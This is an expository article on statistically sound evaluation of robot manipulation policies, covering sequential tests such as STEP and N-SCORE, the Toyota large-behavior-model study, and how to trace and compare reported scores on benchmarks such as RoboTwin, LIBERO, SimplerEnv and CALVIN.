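An ordinary test with 50 trials per policy, more than most real-robot papers run, has 80% power only for gaps of about 25 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%. An evaluator who gets an inconclusive result will be tempted to run a few more trials and test again.

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% false-positive rate only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. If the evaluator instead tests two equal policies after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials each and stops at the first significant result, each test is another chance to mistake a random lead for a real difference. With a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction, testing at five evenly spaced points raises the false-positive rate to about 14%, and testing at ten raises it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of trials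 and tests, the evaluator will eventually get a significant result even though the policies are equal.

A sequential test allows for these looks in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP. The evaluator first chooses the accepted false-positive rate and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the evaluator checks the number of trials so far and each policy's successes against a precomputed rule. The result is that the new policy is better, that the baseline is better, or that another pair is needed. STEP spreads the accepted 5% risk of a false positive over all the looks, so ending the test early takes a larger lead. If the evaluator reaches the maximum without an answer, the comparison stays undecided.

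In simulated comparisons, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It handles only success or failure, so it cannot use partial credit.

### N-SCORE and progress scores

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1. The score can be a yes-or-no outcome or the share of subtasks completed. The team presented the test at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

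1. The evaluator chooses the accepted false-positive rate α, here 5%, and a maximum number of trials. A running total *X* starts at 1.
2. Before each pair of trials, the software chooses a weight ξ between 0 and 1, using only the results so far.
3. Both policies run, and the evaluator records the baseline's score *r₀* and the new policy's score *r₁*.
4. The software multiplies *X* by 1 + ξ(*r₁* − *r₀*).
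5. If *X* has reached 1/α, which is 20, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better. Otherwise the next pair begins.

*X* is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a fraction ξ of it on the new policy before each pair. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and yes-or-no scores, a pair that only the new policy passes multiplies *X* by 1.5, a pair that only the baseline passes halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss raise *X* to 25.6, which ends the test. With one loss, it takes ten wins. With ξ = 1, five wins in a row are enough, but a single loss reduces *X* to zero. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in, to make *X* grow as fast as possible on average.

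If the new policy is no better than the baseline, *r₁* − *r₀* is zero or negative on average, so *X* does not grow on average, whatever the choice of ξ. A gambler who always stops at 20 dollars therefore ends with at most one dollar on average, which means the gambler reaches 20 dollars at most one time in 20. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds whenever the evaluator looks, so checking after every pair does not weaken the limit on false positives. To also look for evidence that the baseline is better, the evaluator can run a second total with the policies swapped.

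Progress scores can speed this up because they provide evidence from pairs that yes-or-no scoring treats as ties. Suppose both policies fail, but the new one completes six of eight subtasks and the baseline completes two. With ξ = 0.5, progress scores raise *X* by 25%, while yes-or-no scores leave it unchanged.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues replayed the Toyota study's trials on ten long tasks and counted how many they would have needed to reach a verdict. For tasks with no verdict, they counted every trial.

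| Tasks | All trials in the study | STEP with yes-or-no outcomes | N-SCORE with progress scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On the real apple-cutting task, 50 trials per policy were not enough to distinguish the policies by success rate, but 29 were enough to distinguish them by progress score. Each figure comes from a single sequence of trials, so a repeat of the experiment could end after fewer or more trials.

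Most of this saving comes from stopping early and using progress scores, and little from N-SCORE itself. With the same progress scores, an older sequential test called WSR needed 604 simulated and 260 real trials. N-SCORE did better than WSR on synthetic data with continuous scores, averaging 207 trials per policy against 247. For yes-or-no outcomes, STEP remains the better choice, averaging 95 trials on synthetic data against 118 for N-SCORE. N-SCORE needs more trials because its false-positive risk tends to stay below the 5% allowed.

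As with the stage scores described earlier, a better progress score does not imply a better success rate. Evaluators should choose the measure before the first trial, because trying both and reporting the favourable one raises the chance of a false positive.

### The Toyota study of large behavior models

Large behavior models (LBMs) are policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks. To test whether this broad training helps, the Toyota team trained LBMs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It compared three policies with the same network design: one trained from scratch on a single task, an LBM with only the broad training, and an LBM trained further (finetuned) on that task. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

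The real trials ran in bundles, in which an evaluator tested every policy from the same starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. After each trial, the evaluator answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, and the answers were used to compute a progress score. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded trials and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.3% of the answers overall. The team tried to make tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, so that a better policy could score noticeably higher.

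The charts use letters to summarise the tests. Two policies that share a letter are not distinguishable at the 95% level, and all other pairs are. If three policies are labelled "a", "ab" and "b", the first and third differ, but the second is not distinguishable from either. Comparing three policies takes three tests, so the team divided the 5% risk of a false positive among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

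It did not correct for the number of tasks in a chart. If three policies were equally good on all 16 tasks, and each task had a 5% chance of falsely separating them, the chance of at least one false separation would be 56%. A surprising result on a single task therefore needs further evidence. In one simulated task, recordings showed that the finetuned LBM lost to the single-task policy because the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials.

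The table counts the tasks on which the finetuned LBM was significantly better than the single-task policy. Changed conditions include new lighting, camera positions and object colours.

| Tasks | Conditions | Better success rate | Better progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated, included in the broad training | Normal | 3 | Not reported |
| 16 simulated, included in the broad training | Changed | 10 | Not reported |
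| 5 long simulated, new | Normal | 3 | 4 |
| 5 long simulated, new | Changed | 1 | 4 |
| 5 long real, new | Normal | 2 | 4 |

When the team pooled the tasks, the finetuned LBM was significantly better than the single-task policies in every setting. Broad training helped most under changed conditions and when learning new tasks from little data. On a real breakfast-table task, an LBM finetuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations made more progress than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Overall, finetuned LBMs matched single-task policies with a third to a fifth of the data. In simulation, performance also rose smoothly with the amount of broad training data. Without finetuning, the LBM was no better than the single-task policies overall, and it was worse on real robots under normal conditions.

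The lack of a significant difference on many tasks is weak evidence that the policies perform equally well. With 200 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, a single uncorrected test has 80% power only for gaps of about 12 points or more, so a ten-point improvement could easily have gone undetected on most of the 16 tasks.

The team could measure many of its effects only by running more trials than usual, and it warns that many robotics papers may be reporting noise. It also found that the way developers scale the training data often matters more than the network design. It learned this partly through its own mistake, a bug that applied the wrong scaling to some of the LBM's broad training data. In a smaller simulated rerun, fixing the bug made little difference under normal conditions but helped under changed ones.

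In April 2026 the team published the outcomes of individual trials for nearly all its comparisons, so others can apply their own tests.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

Suppose a lab's baseline policy succeeds about 80% of the time on the ten-task design described earlier, and the lab hopes a new policy will reach 85%.

1. Write down the claim and the measure before testing. "This checkpoint succeeds more often" needs one checkpoint per policy. "This training method is better" needs several training runs of each method, with the trials divided among them.

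2. Change one thing. Both policies should have the same demonstrations, data scaling and amount of tuning, except where the claim concerns one of these. Each also needs the same rule for choosing its checkpoint.

3. Calculate the number of trials. Without pairing, telling 80% from 85% takes about 710 trials per policy, more than the 500 in the public test. If the new policy alone succeeds in 10% of trials and the baseline alone in 5%, a paired test needs about 365. A small pilot, with trials that the laboratory leaves out of the final test, can show how often the outcomes differ.

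4. Rerun the baseline. A published score may come from another simulator version, time limit or machine. Both policies should run from the same saved states, with the same software and checker. On a real robot, the trials should be blind and in random order, as in the Toyota study.

5. Fix the test and the stopping rule. Simulated trials are cheap enough to run all 500 and test once. On a real robot, a sequential test saves time: STEP for success rates, N-SCORE for progress. The laboratory should set the maximum number of trials in advance and must not switch to an ordinary test halfway.

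6. Allow for every comparison. Three policies make three pairs, so each test gets a third of the 5% risk. In N-SCORE, the threshold for *X* then rises from 20 to 60. Teams with dozens of policies may prefer a rating system built from pairwise votes, but its ratings need uncertainty ranges too.

7. Report the size of the difference along with the verdict. Suppose the new policy alone succeeds in 50 of the 500 trials and the baseline alone in 25. The lead is five points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 8.4 points. Because this design uses each table layout for all ten tasks, trials from the same layout may not be independent, and the laboratory should check the interval by resampling whole layouts. It should publish every outcome either way, and describe a test that reaches no verdict as undecided, together with the smallest gap it could reliably have detected.

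## Finding out which test a reported number comes from

Recent papers report success rates of 44.5%, 64.9% and 72.8% for X-VLA on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. Published figures for π0.5 include 46.2%, 58.4%, 60.5% and 79.8%. These figures can all be correct, because the benchmark's name doesn't specify what data the policy was trained on, which scenes it was tested in or who trained it. Readers need to find those details before comparing two scores.

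### Seven scores for two policies

RoboTwin's standard training set has 50 demonstrations per task from clean scenes and 500 from randomised ones. Some researchers train on both parts, while others train only on the clean part so that the randomised scenes test whether the policy copes with unfamiliar surroundings. Either way, they usually test in both kinds of scene, then report one of the two success rates or their mean.

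X-VLA's 72.8% comes from *Motus* (2025), which introduced a policy of the same name. Motus's developers finetuned X-VLA themselves on both parts of the data for 40,000 training steps and ran 100 trials per task. X-VLA scored 72.80% in clean scenes and 72.84% in randomised ones. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists X-VLA at 44.5% after training on clean scenes only, which is the mean of 68.0% in clean scenes and 20.9% in randomised ones.

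Song and colleagues ran X-VLA's public weights, in clean scenes only, to get trials they could rescore with their repaired checkers. The 64.9% is the score from those trials under the original checkers. Jiang and colleagues note that X-VLA's developers did not use the 50 + 500 training set for their own RoboTwin result. The closest match for the 64.9% is therefore probably the 68.0%, which is not part of either of the other two headline numbers.

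Two of the four figures for π0.5, 60.5% in the *CogACT2* comparison and 58.4% in *PerturBot* (2026), come from clean-only training. The other two come from training on both parts but differ by more than 33 points. Liang and colleagues list 79.8%, while Song and colleagues measured 46.2% using a checkpoint that the *Motus* developers had trained as a baseline.

In clean scenes, π0.5 trained on the same kind of data has scored 82.7% in one table and 43.0% in another. *Motus* trained every model for 40,000 steps to compare pretraining methods. That may have been too few for π0.5, although X-VLA reached 72.8% under the same limit. *Motus* reports a lead of over 45 points over π0.5, which matches the clean-scene scores of 88.7% and 43.0%. Against the version of π0.5 that scored 82.7%, the lead would be six points.

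| Policy and score | Training scenes | Test scenes | Who ran or listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, 44.5% | Clean | Mean of clean (68.0%) and randomised (20.9%) | Listed by Liang and colleagues and in *PerturBot* |
| X-VLA, 64.9% | Public weights, probably not the 50 + 500 set | Clean | Run by Song and colleagues |
| X-VLA, 72.8% | Clean and randomised | Clean (72.80%) or randomised (72.84%) | Trained and run for *Motus* |
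| π0.5, 46.2% | Clean and randomised | Clean | Trained for *Motus*, run by Song and colleagues |
| π0.5, 58.4% | Clean | Mean of clean (70.7%) and randomised (46.0%) | Listed in *PerturBot* |
| π0.5, 60.5% | Clean | Mean of clean (73.1%) and randomised (47.9%) | Listed by Liang and colleagues |
| π0.5, 79.8% | Clean and randomised | Mean of clean (82.7%) and randomised (76.8%) | Listed by Liang and colleagues and in *PerturBot* |

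Even the same weights don't always give the same score. *Motus* reports 43.0% in clean scenes for its π0.5 checkpoint, and Song and colleagues measured the same checkpoint at 46.2%. The first figure comes from 5,000 trials and the second from only about 1,000, judging by how many verdicts changed when Song and colleagues rescored them, so chance alone could explain the gap. Other reruns agree closely with published scores. LingBot-VA, for example, scored 93.1% in the rerun and 92.9% in published tables.

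A mean over the two kinds of scene can also be far from both scores. A policy called Fast-WAM, trained only on clean scenes, succeeded in 77.8% of clean trials and 1.9% of randomised ones, and the tables list it at 39.9%. CogACT2 has six scores on RoboTwin. After training only on clean scenes, it scored 90.4% on clean scenes and 74.0% on randomised ones, with a mean of 82.2%. After training on both, it scored 95.9% and 94.8%, with a mean of 95.3%. The paper's introduction quotes 74.0% and 95.3% side by side, although the first is the score on the randomised test alone and the second is a mean of both tests.

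### Results copied from other papers

Rerunning every earlier policy takes a lot of work, so authors often copy published scores. Liang and colleagues explain that their baselines are either published results or their own tests of finetuned checkpoints, but their RoboTwin table does not mark which is which. *PerturBot* is clearer. It credits its whole table to the paper on another policy, InternW0, and warns in the caption that the rows come from different training recipes. It bases its own claim on a separate comparison in which π0.5 has matched training.

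Both papers list X-VLA at 68.0%, 20.9% and 44.5%. These are almost certainly the same measurements, so the second table adds no evidence. Identical decimals in several papers usually indicate copying.

Reported scores also change from one paper to another. *Motubrain* (2026) lists X-VLA at 72.9% in clean scenes, a tenth of a point above the original 72.80%. That slip is harmless, but other gaps are larger. Under clean and randomised training, the policy ABot-M0 has 81.2% in clean scenes according to *PerturBot* and 86.1% according to Liang and colleagues. LingBot-VLA has 86.5% in *Motubrain* and 88.6% in *CogACT2*. A later release of the model or a new test could explain either gap.

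The policy's name can also be misleading. *DAM-VLA* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a row for π0 in its SimplerEnv tables, but a footnote identifies the model as open-pi-zero, trained on a single public dataset. A reader who takes it for Physical Intelligence's own π0 would be comparing against the wrong model. The paper also follows an earlier paper for its number of trials, so a reader who needs the count has to look there.

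### LIBERO: names, suites and models

LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-10 are the same suite. The second name is confusing, because LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal also have ten tasks each.

"The LIBERO average" usually means the mean of these four suites, but it can also leave out one, typically Long, or add LIBERO-90 as a fifth. The choice matters most for weaker policies. OpenVLA's published scores are 84.7% on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on Long. Its mean is 76.5% over all four and 84.1% without Long. A five-suite mean also depends on how the suites are weighted. If each suite counts equally, one task in a ten-task suite counts as much as nine tasks in LIBERO-90.

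The number of models behind a score also matters. Many researchers finetune one model per suite. Jiang and colleagues did so for their small policy, and also chose the learning rate, the amount of image augmentation and the training time separately for each suite. The policy's 97.6% average therefore comes from four networks, none of which learned all 40 tasks. Reaching the same average with a single model is harder, because that model must also identify which of the 40 tasks it faces. Papers usually mark the difference with phrases such as "per suite" or "multi-task".

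The training demonstrations also vary. The full set for the four LIBERO suites has 2,000, or 50 per task. OpenVLA's developers replayed them in the simulator, dropped those that no longer succeeded and cut out steps in which the arm barely moved. This left 1,693, or about 42 per task on average, and other developers have since trained on this filtered set. "The standard LIBERO data" can therefore mean either set.

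LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro are separate benchmarks that alter LIBERO's scenes and instructions. Liang and colleagues report that π0.5 scores 96.9% on LIBERO, 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus and 58.6% on LIBERO-Pro. The LIBERO-Pro score covers four of that benchmark's kinds of change. It excludes changes to the environment, which Liang and colleagues consider unstable, so it is not comparable with an average that includes them.

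### SimplerEnv: two settings and unequal time limits

SimplerEnv has two settings for its Google robot. Visual matching makes the simulated scene look as much like the real one as possible. Variant aggregation averages over versions of the scene with other backgrounds, lighting, table textures and distracting objects. The WidowX arm has only the visual-matching setting. A "SimplerEnv score" can therefore be any of three numbers, as the averages that Peng and colleagues list show:

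| Policy | WidowX, visual matching | Google robot, visual matching | Google robot, variant aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 2% | 28% | 37% |
| CogACT | 52% | 72% | 62% |
| DAM-VLA | 71% | 83% | 81% |

Scores from the two settings can differ even more on single tasks. OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 14% of trials with visual matching and 64% with variant aggregation, so the single matched scene was harder for this policy than the varied scenes.

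Some rows are incomplete. The Google robot has four tasks, and the hardest for many policies is to open a drawer and put an apple inside. SpatialVLA has results for only the other three, with a mean of 73.7% under visual matching. CogACT averages 83.0% on those three tasks, but its four-task average is 72% because it scored 39% on the apple task. Peng and colleagues rightly leave SpatialVLA's average blank.

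Time limits also differ. For LIBERO, published limits range from 300 to 600 steps, as the opening section described. Jiang and colleagues reran four policies on SimplerEnv's block-stacking task with the standard limit of 60 steps, and note that several of these policies' published scores used longer limits. X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of the rerun trials. Its developers had reported 92 successes in 96 trials across the four WidowX tasks. Even if all four failures had been in block stacking, it would have succeeded in 20 of 24 stacking trials, or 83%. The time limit is the first thing to check, though it may not explain the whole gap.

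### One benchmark name, several task lists

RLBench has 100 tasks, but a line of work on policies that use depth cameras reports results on only 18 of them. *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention. It trains on 100 demonstrations per task and runs five rounds of 25 trials per task, or 2,250 trials in all. Its policy averages 93.7% success, with 76.8% on placing cups and 100% on several other tasks.

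Unlike a VLA on LIBERO, these policies choose the next key pose for the robot's hand at each decision, and in RLBench a motion planner works out how to get there. The score therefore measures the policy and the planner together. The paper attaches a ± to each score and refers to the five rounds both as random seeds and as evaluation runs. The ± probably reflects repeated testing rather than repeated training.

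RoboCasa and RoboCasa365 share a simulator and a name, but scores on them differ widely. The best score that Jiang and colleagues found for RoboCasa's usual 24 tasks is 79.2%, while GR00T N1.5 averaged 20.0% on RoboCasa365's standard test. GR00T N1.5 also scored 41.2% on RoboCasa365, but only on the 13 tasks that Song and colleagues rescored.

Meta-World's MT50 test uses all 50 of the benchmark's tasks. Many papers sort the tasks into 28 easy, 11 medium, 6 hard and 5 very hard ones. Some then average over the four tiers and others over the 50 tasks. A policy that scored 90%, 60%, 40% and 30% on the tiers would average 55% over tiers and 71.4% over tasks.

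Meta-World's maintainers also replaced its reward functions at one point, so reinforcement learning results may use either version. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean and colleagues identified which version earlier results used and released software that can reproduce both. The change matters less for VLAs, because policies trained only on demonstrations don't use the reward.

RoboDojo's official success rate is the mean of five category averages (generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks), so a task in a small category counts for more than a task in a large one.

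### Recomputing an average

Readers can often use arithmetic to check how an average was calculated. Peng and colleagues tested a real robot on putting a cup into a bowl, with five trials in each of 16 conditions. They report 91.4% in familiar conditions, 82.2% in unfamiliar ones and 86.8% overall. With 80 trials, the first two percentages fit 32 successes in 35 trials and 37 in 45. Pooling the trials gives 69 of 80, or 86.3%, so the reported 86.8% must be the average of the two percentages. The difference is small here because the two groups have similar sizes and scores.

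Some reported percentages measure partial progress rather than the success rate. On real robots, *Motus* gives partial credit for each stage of a task. π0.5 scored 62% on fetching a cup of water from a dispenser, but its success rate was 10%. In ten trials, it grasped the cup and got no further five times, filled it without finishing four times, and completed the task once. The Motus policy scored 96% and completed eight of its ten trials.

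### How much "pick-and-place" covers

RoboTwin alone has dozens of pick-and-place tasks, although abstracts often use the term as if it named a single skill. A policy can do some of these tasks almost perfectly and fail at others. The small policy of Jiang and colleagues, which has no language model, put cans into a plastic box in 97% of clean trials and moved a stapler onto a pad in 6%. The next table compares it with the three policies from *Motus* on six placing tasks. All four policies were trained on the same 50 + 500 demonstrations per task and tested in clean scenes.

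| RoboTwin task | Small policy | π0.5 | X-VLA | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread into a basket | 83% | 48% | 81% | 91% |
| Object onto a stand | 79% | 74% | 86% | 98% |
| Can into a basket | 50% | 19% | 49% | 81% |
| Two shoes into place | 24% | 12% | 79% | 93% |
| Bottles into a dustbin | 9% | 12% | 74% | 81% |
| Stapler onto a pad | 6% | 16% | 78% | 83% |

The tasks do not have a fixed order of difficulty. The small policy matches X-VLA on the bread and the can but trails it by more than 50 points on the last three rows. Some of the difficulty also comes from the scoring. On the stapler task, the checker requires an angle that the instruction does not mention.

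Real-robot tests with the same label differ just as much. The one by Peng and colleagues uses a single instruction, to move a cup, with 50 demonstrations. *PerturBot* reports on a test called General PnP (pick-and-place) with six objects, three containers and 50 stored layouts, and the instruction names both the object and its destination. The first test measures whether the robot can move the cup, while the second also requires it to choose the right object and destination.

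### When a report summarises a benchmark

Reported numbers lose more detail when they are quoted outside the research literature. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, reports that robots succeed at 12% of "real household tasks". "Real" could mean that the robots worked in people's homes, or that people really do these kinds of tasks at home. A likely source is BEHAVIOR-1K, whose 1,000 everyday activities take place in simulated homes. If so, no physical robot attempted the tasks, and "12% of simulated household tasks" would be accurate.

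Anyone quoting the figure should also find out how many activities it covers, whether it describes the best policy or an average, and whether it counts only completed tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K also reports the share of goal conditions met, which gives credit for unfinished work. Without these details, the 12% cannot support a claim about how robots perform in homes. Next year's figure will show progress only if it comes from the same test.

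### A checklist for tracing a score

1. Find the paper whose authors ran the trials. If a table credits another paper, go there, and repeat until the trail ends.
2. Write down the exact benchmark, its version and the list of tasks. "RoboCasa" or "RLBench" alone is not enough.
3. Find out who trained the policy, on which demonstrations and for how long. A baseline that a competitor finetuned is a different policy from the developers' own release.
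4. Check whether one model did all the tasks, or whether there was one per suite or per task.
5. Identify the test scenes: clean or randomised, visual matching or variant aggregation, familiar or new.
6. Look up the time limit, the number of trials and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.
7. Check that the percentage counts completed tasks, and whether the robot was real or simulated.
8. Recompute the average from the task or suite scores, and see whether any are missing.

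If two scores differ on any of these points, the gap between them may have little to do with the policies. A fair comparison either reruns both policies under one protocol or uses only the parts of the tests that match, such as the three shared tasks in SimplerEnv.

Authors can spare their readers most of this work by putting the details next to the number. Here is how a laboratory could report its baseline policy on the ten-task design from earlier, with invented results:

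| Policy | Training | Test | Trials | Result | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline VLA, last checkpoint | One model for all ten tasks; 500 teleoperated demonstrations, no other data from this simulator | Ten-task design, public layouts, simulated; 15-second limit; new images every 10 actions | 50 per task, 500 in all | 400 successes, 80% (95% interval 76–83%); lowest task 31 of 50 | The laboratory itself |

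For a copied result, the last column would name the original source, so the entry for X-VLA's 72.8% would read "trained and run by the developers of Motus".

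## Checking what a high score shows

Even a fully documented score only describes how often one policy succeeded under one set of conditions. Readers usually want to conclude more, such as that the policy understands instructions or can find an object wherever it is. Researchers check such conclusions by looking for a policy that lacks the ability but gets the same score, or by changing the test so that a policy without it should do worse.

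### A network that cannot read

Jiang and colleagues call a policy a shortcut if it reaches a high score without the ability people assume the score shows. They borrowed the idea from audits of image benchmarks. In one test of questions about pictures, a program that never looked at the pictures could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" and be right 87% of the time.

Large VLAs have the top LIBERO scores, so people tend to take a high score as a sign that a policy understands language and needed its size and pretraining on robot data to get there. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained a small network with about 90 million parameters, compared with seven billion for OpenVLA. It uses DINOv2, a public image encoder, to turn camera images into numbers, and a few simple layers to turn these into arm movements. It has no language model and was not pretrained on large robot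 datasets.

Instead of the instruction, the network receives a list of numbers that stands for the task. These numbers start random and change during training, so "put the bowl on the plate" becomes something like "task 7". This is possible because LIBERO's test uses the same fixed sentences as its training data.

| Test | Small network | Widely cited VLA | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
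| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | OpenVLA, 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | OpenVLA, 88.4% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | OpenVLA, 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | OpenVLA, 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, ABC→D (tasks out of five) | 3.24 | RoboFlamingo, 2.48 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | X-VLA, 72.8% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 18.8% | GR00T N1, 49.6% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.0% | X-VLA, 95.8% | 97.9% |

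On three of the four LIBERO suites, the network came within a percentage point of the best published score. These figures use the best checkpoint for each suite, but even the last checkpoints averaged 95.1%, far above OpenVLA's score.

Jiang and colleagues claim only that a high LIBERO score is not, on its own, evidence of general manipulation ability. They compare it to passing a written driving test by memorising the answer key. That pass is not evidence that the person can drive, but other people who pass may drive well. Similarly, a VLA that scores 99% on LIBERO may understand language well. The small network does grasp and place objects from camera images in closed loop, but it has no way to understand a sentence it has not seen.

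The low scores in the table are harder to interpret. One network failed on RoboCasa, but a different shortcut might still work there. SimplerEnv's usual training data has no small fixed set of instructions, so on that benchmark the network did receive an encoding of the text, and its 0% is weak evidence about whether the benchmark requires language. Jiang and colleagues found another easy way to score high on SimplerEnv.

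### Training next to the test

A high score on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks is meant to show that a policy trained on real-robot recordings also works in the simulated copy, but developers are also allowed to train in the simulator.

Jiang and colleagues wrote scripts that recorded 120 successful demonstrations for each of the four tasks. Five demonstrations started near each of the 24 official starting arrangements, with the objects shifted by only about 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter network for each task, with no robot pretraining. Out of 24 trials per task, the networks succeeded in 24 at stacking blocks, 23 with the carrot, 21 with the spoon and 23 with the eggplant. That makes 91 of 96, one fewer than X-VLA's developers reported for a model with 900 million parameters.

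The experiment proves that such a policy exists. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the scripts to get a high score on this grid, so the result is not a fair estimate of the networks' success rate. It also doesn't show that X-VLA got its score this way. But a reader who sees 95% on SimplerEnv cannot tell whether a policy transferred skills from real recordings or trained on data close to the test. Jiang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks restrict the training data or require developers to state how close it is to the test.

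The check makes sense only where the usual training data lie far from the test, which is not the case on LIBERO.

### Redrawing the starting states

Jiang and colleagues use the term "sample overfitting" for a policy being suited specifically to a benchmark's stored starting states. They test for it by drawing new states with the same generator. On LIBERO, the success rates of three VLAs changed by −0.6, +0.3 and −0.1 percentage points over 10,000 new trials per model. On CALVIN, new task chains changed the average number of tasks completed by at most 0.11.

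A policy can also overfit to the narrow range of situations that all the test states come from, which Jiang and colleagues call distribution overfitting. Testing on new states from the same range cannot reveal this, so LIBERO's stable scores do not rule it out. Detecting it requires test states from a wider range that the training data still cover.

This is possible in CALVIN because the blocks start in many positions during training, while the official test in scene D uses fixed ones. Jiang and colleagues sampled new starting positions from the training range and kept the same 1,000 chains of instructions.

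| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, redrawn positions | Share of score lost | Full chains, official and redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% | 709 and 459 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% | 431 and 296 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% | 209 and 145 |

All three policies do clearly worse when the block positions are redrawn, so CALVIN's official score overstates how well they handle blocks in positions like those in their training data. Jiang and colleagues say that later policies lose more, which would fit researchers gradually tuning their policies to the fixed positions. The table supports this only weakly. X-VLA loses twice as many tasks as RoboFlamingo, but it also completed more at the fixed positions, and all three policies lose nearly the same share. The redrawn positions may simply be harder, for instance when a block lands close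 to the drawer. The ranking of the policies did not change.

Jiang and colleagues changed SimplerEnv's block-stacking task in three ways, one at a time, and ran 288 trials per policy for each change. They reversed the instruction to "yellow on green", started the blocks on top of other blocks, and randomised the positions of the blocks and the arm.

| Policy | Official grid | Blocks start on other blocks | Colours reversed | Random positions |
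|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 20.8% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| DB-MemVLA | 44.8% | 27.4% | 47.6% | 38.9% |
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 31.3% | 53.1% | 55.6% |

The two stronger policies still do well when the colours change but succeed much less often when the blocks start higher. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so these policies may act as if every block sits on the table.

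They argue that all three changes stay within the training data. The evidence is good for the colours, because 41 of the 53,192 real demonstrations stack green on yellow and 30 stack yellow on green. For the raised blocks, they count demonstrations that mention words such as "tower", which does not show how often a block began on top of another. Part of the drop for raised blocks could therefore reflect an unfamiliar situation.

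### LIBERO-PRO and its faulty instructions

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the look of LIBERO's objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, and the surroundings. A changed task gives the robot a new target or goal built from familiar parts. The team tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task. All three had scored above 90% on at least some standard LIBERO tests, but their success rates fell close to zero when objects were moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of LIBERO-Goal trials with moved objects.

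Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised movements, and give examples. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before. Such examples are more informative about the cause of a failure than a low score is, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each one occurred.

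Some of the near-zero scores came from a bug in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues audited LIBERO-PRO and found that its software took the instruction from an old file name instead of the changed task. In one case, the policy received the instruction "turn on the stove" while the success checker required the stove to be off, so a policy that followed the instruction failed. The table shows success rates for one π0.5 checkpoint before and after the fix.

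| Suite and change | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, new task | 0.4% | 53.2% |
| Goal, new task | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Object, new task | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Spatial, moved objects | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| Goal, moved objects | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Object, moved objects | 16.8% | 18.6% |
| Object, new wording | 97.8% | 98.8% |

The repair raised the Spatial score by 52.8 points, so π0.5 follows a new instruction on that suite about half the time. The claim that policies ignore instructions was too strong, at least for this model. The losses for moved objects are real, since the repair barely changed those scores. With 500 trials per score, a five-point gain can't be told from chance.

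The audit also found scenes that loaded old object positions. Objects fell from mid-air and bounced off the table before the robot moved, so no policy could complete those trials.

Published comparisons can mix scores from faulty and repaired versions of a benchmark. The maintainers now recommend reading the instruction from the task itself, and *RageVLA* (2026) does so. On new tasks in the Spatial suite, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) lists its own policy at 58% and π0.5 at 1%, a figure copied from another paper. Chen and colleagues measured 53.2% for π0.5 with correct instructions, so if only the new policy ran with them, most of the 57-point gap comes from the repair.

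The label "LIBERO-PRO, position" is ambiguous too. *RageVLA* documents two tests in the benchmark's files. In one, available for all four suites, objects swap places. In the other, available for LIBERO-Object, only the target object slides along the table. The leaderboard uses only one of these tests.

Moved objects and new tasks are still hard for recent policies. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), trained only on standard LIBERO data, succeeded in 93.0% of trials with new wording and 71.9% with changed objects, but only 18.1% with moved objects and 21.5% with new tasks. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 9.5% for swapped positions and 20.4% for new tasks.

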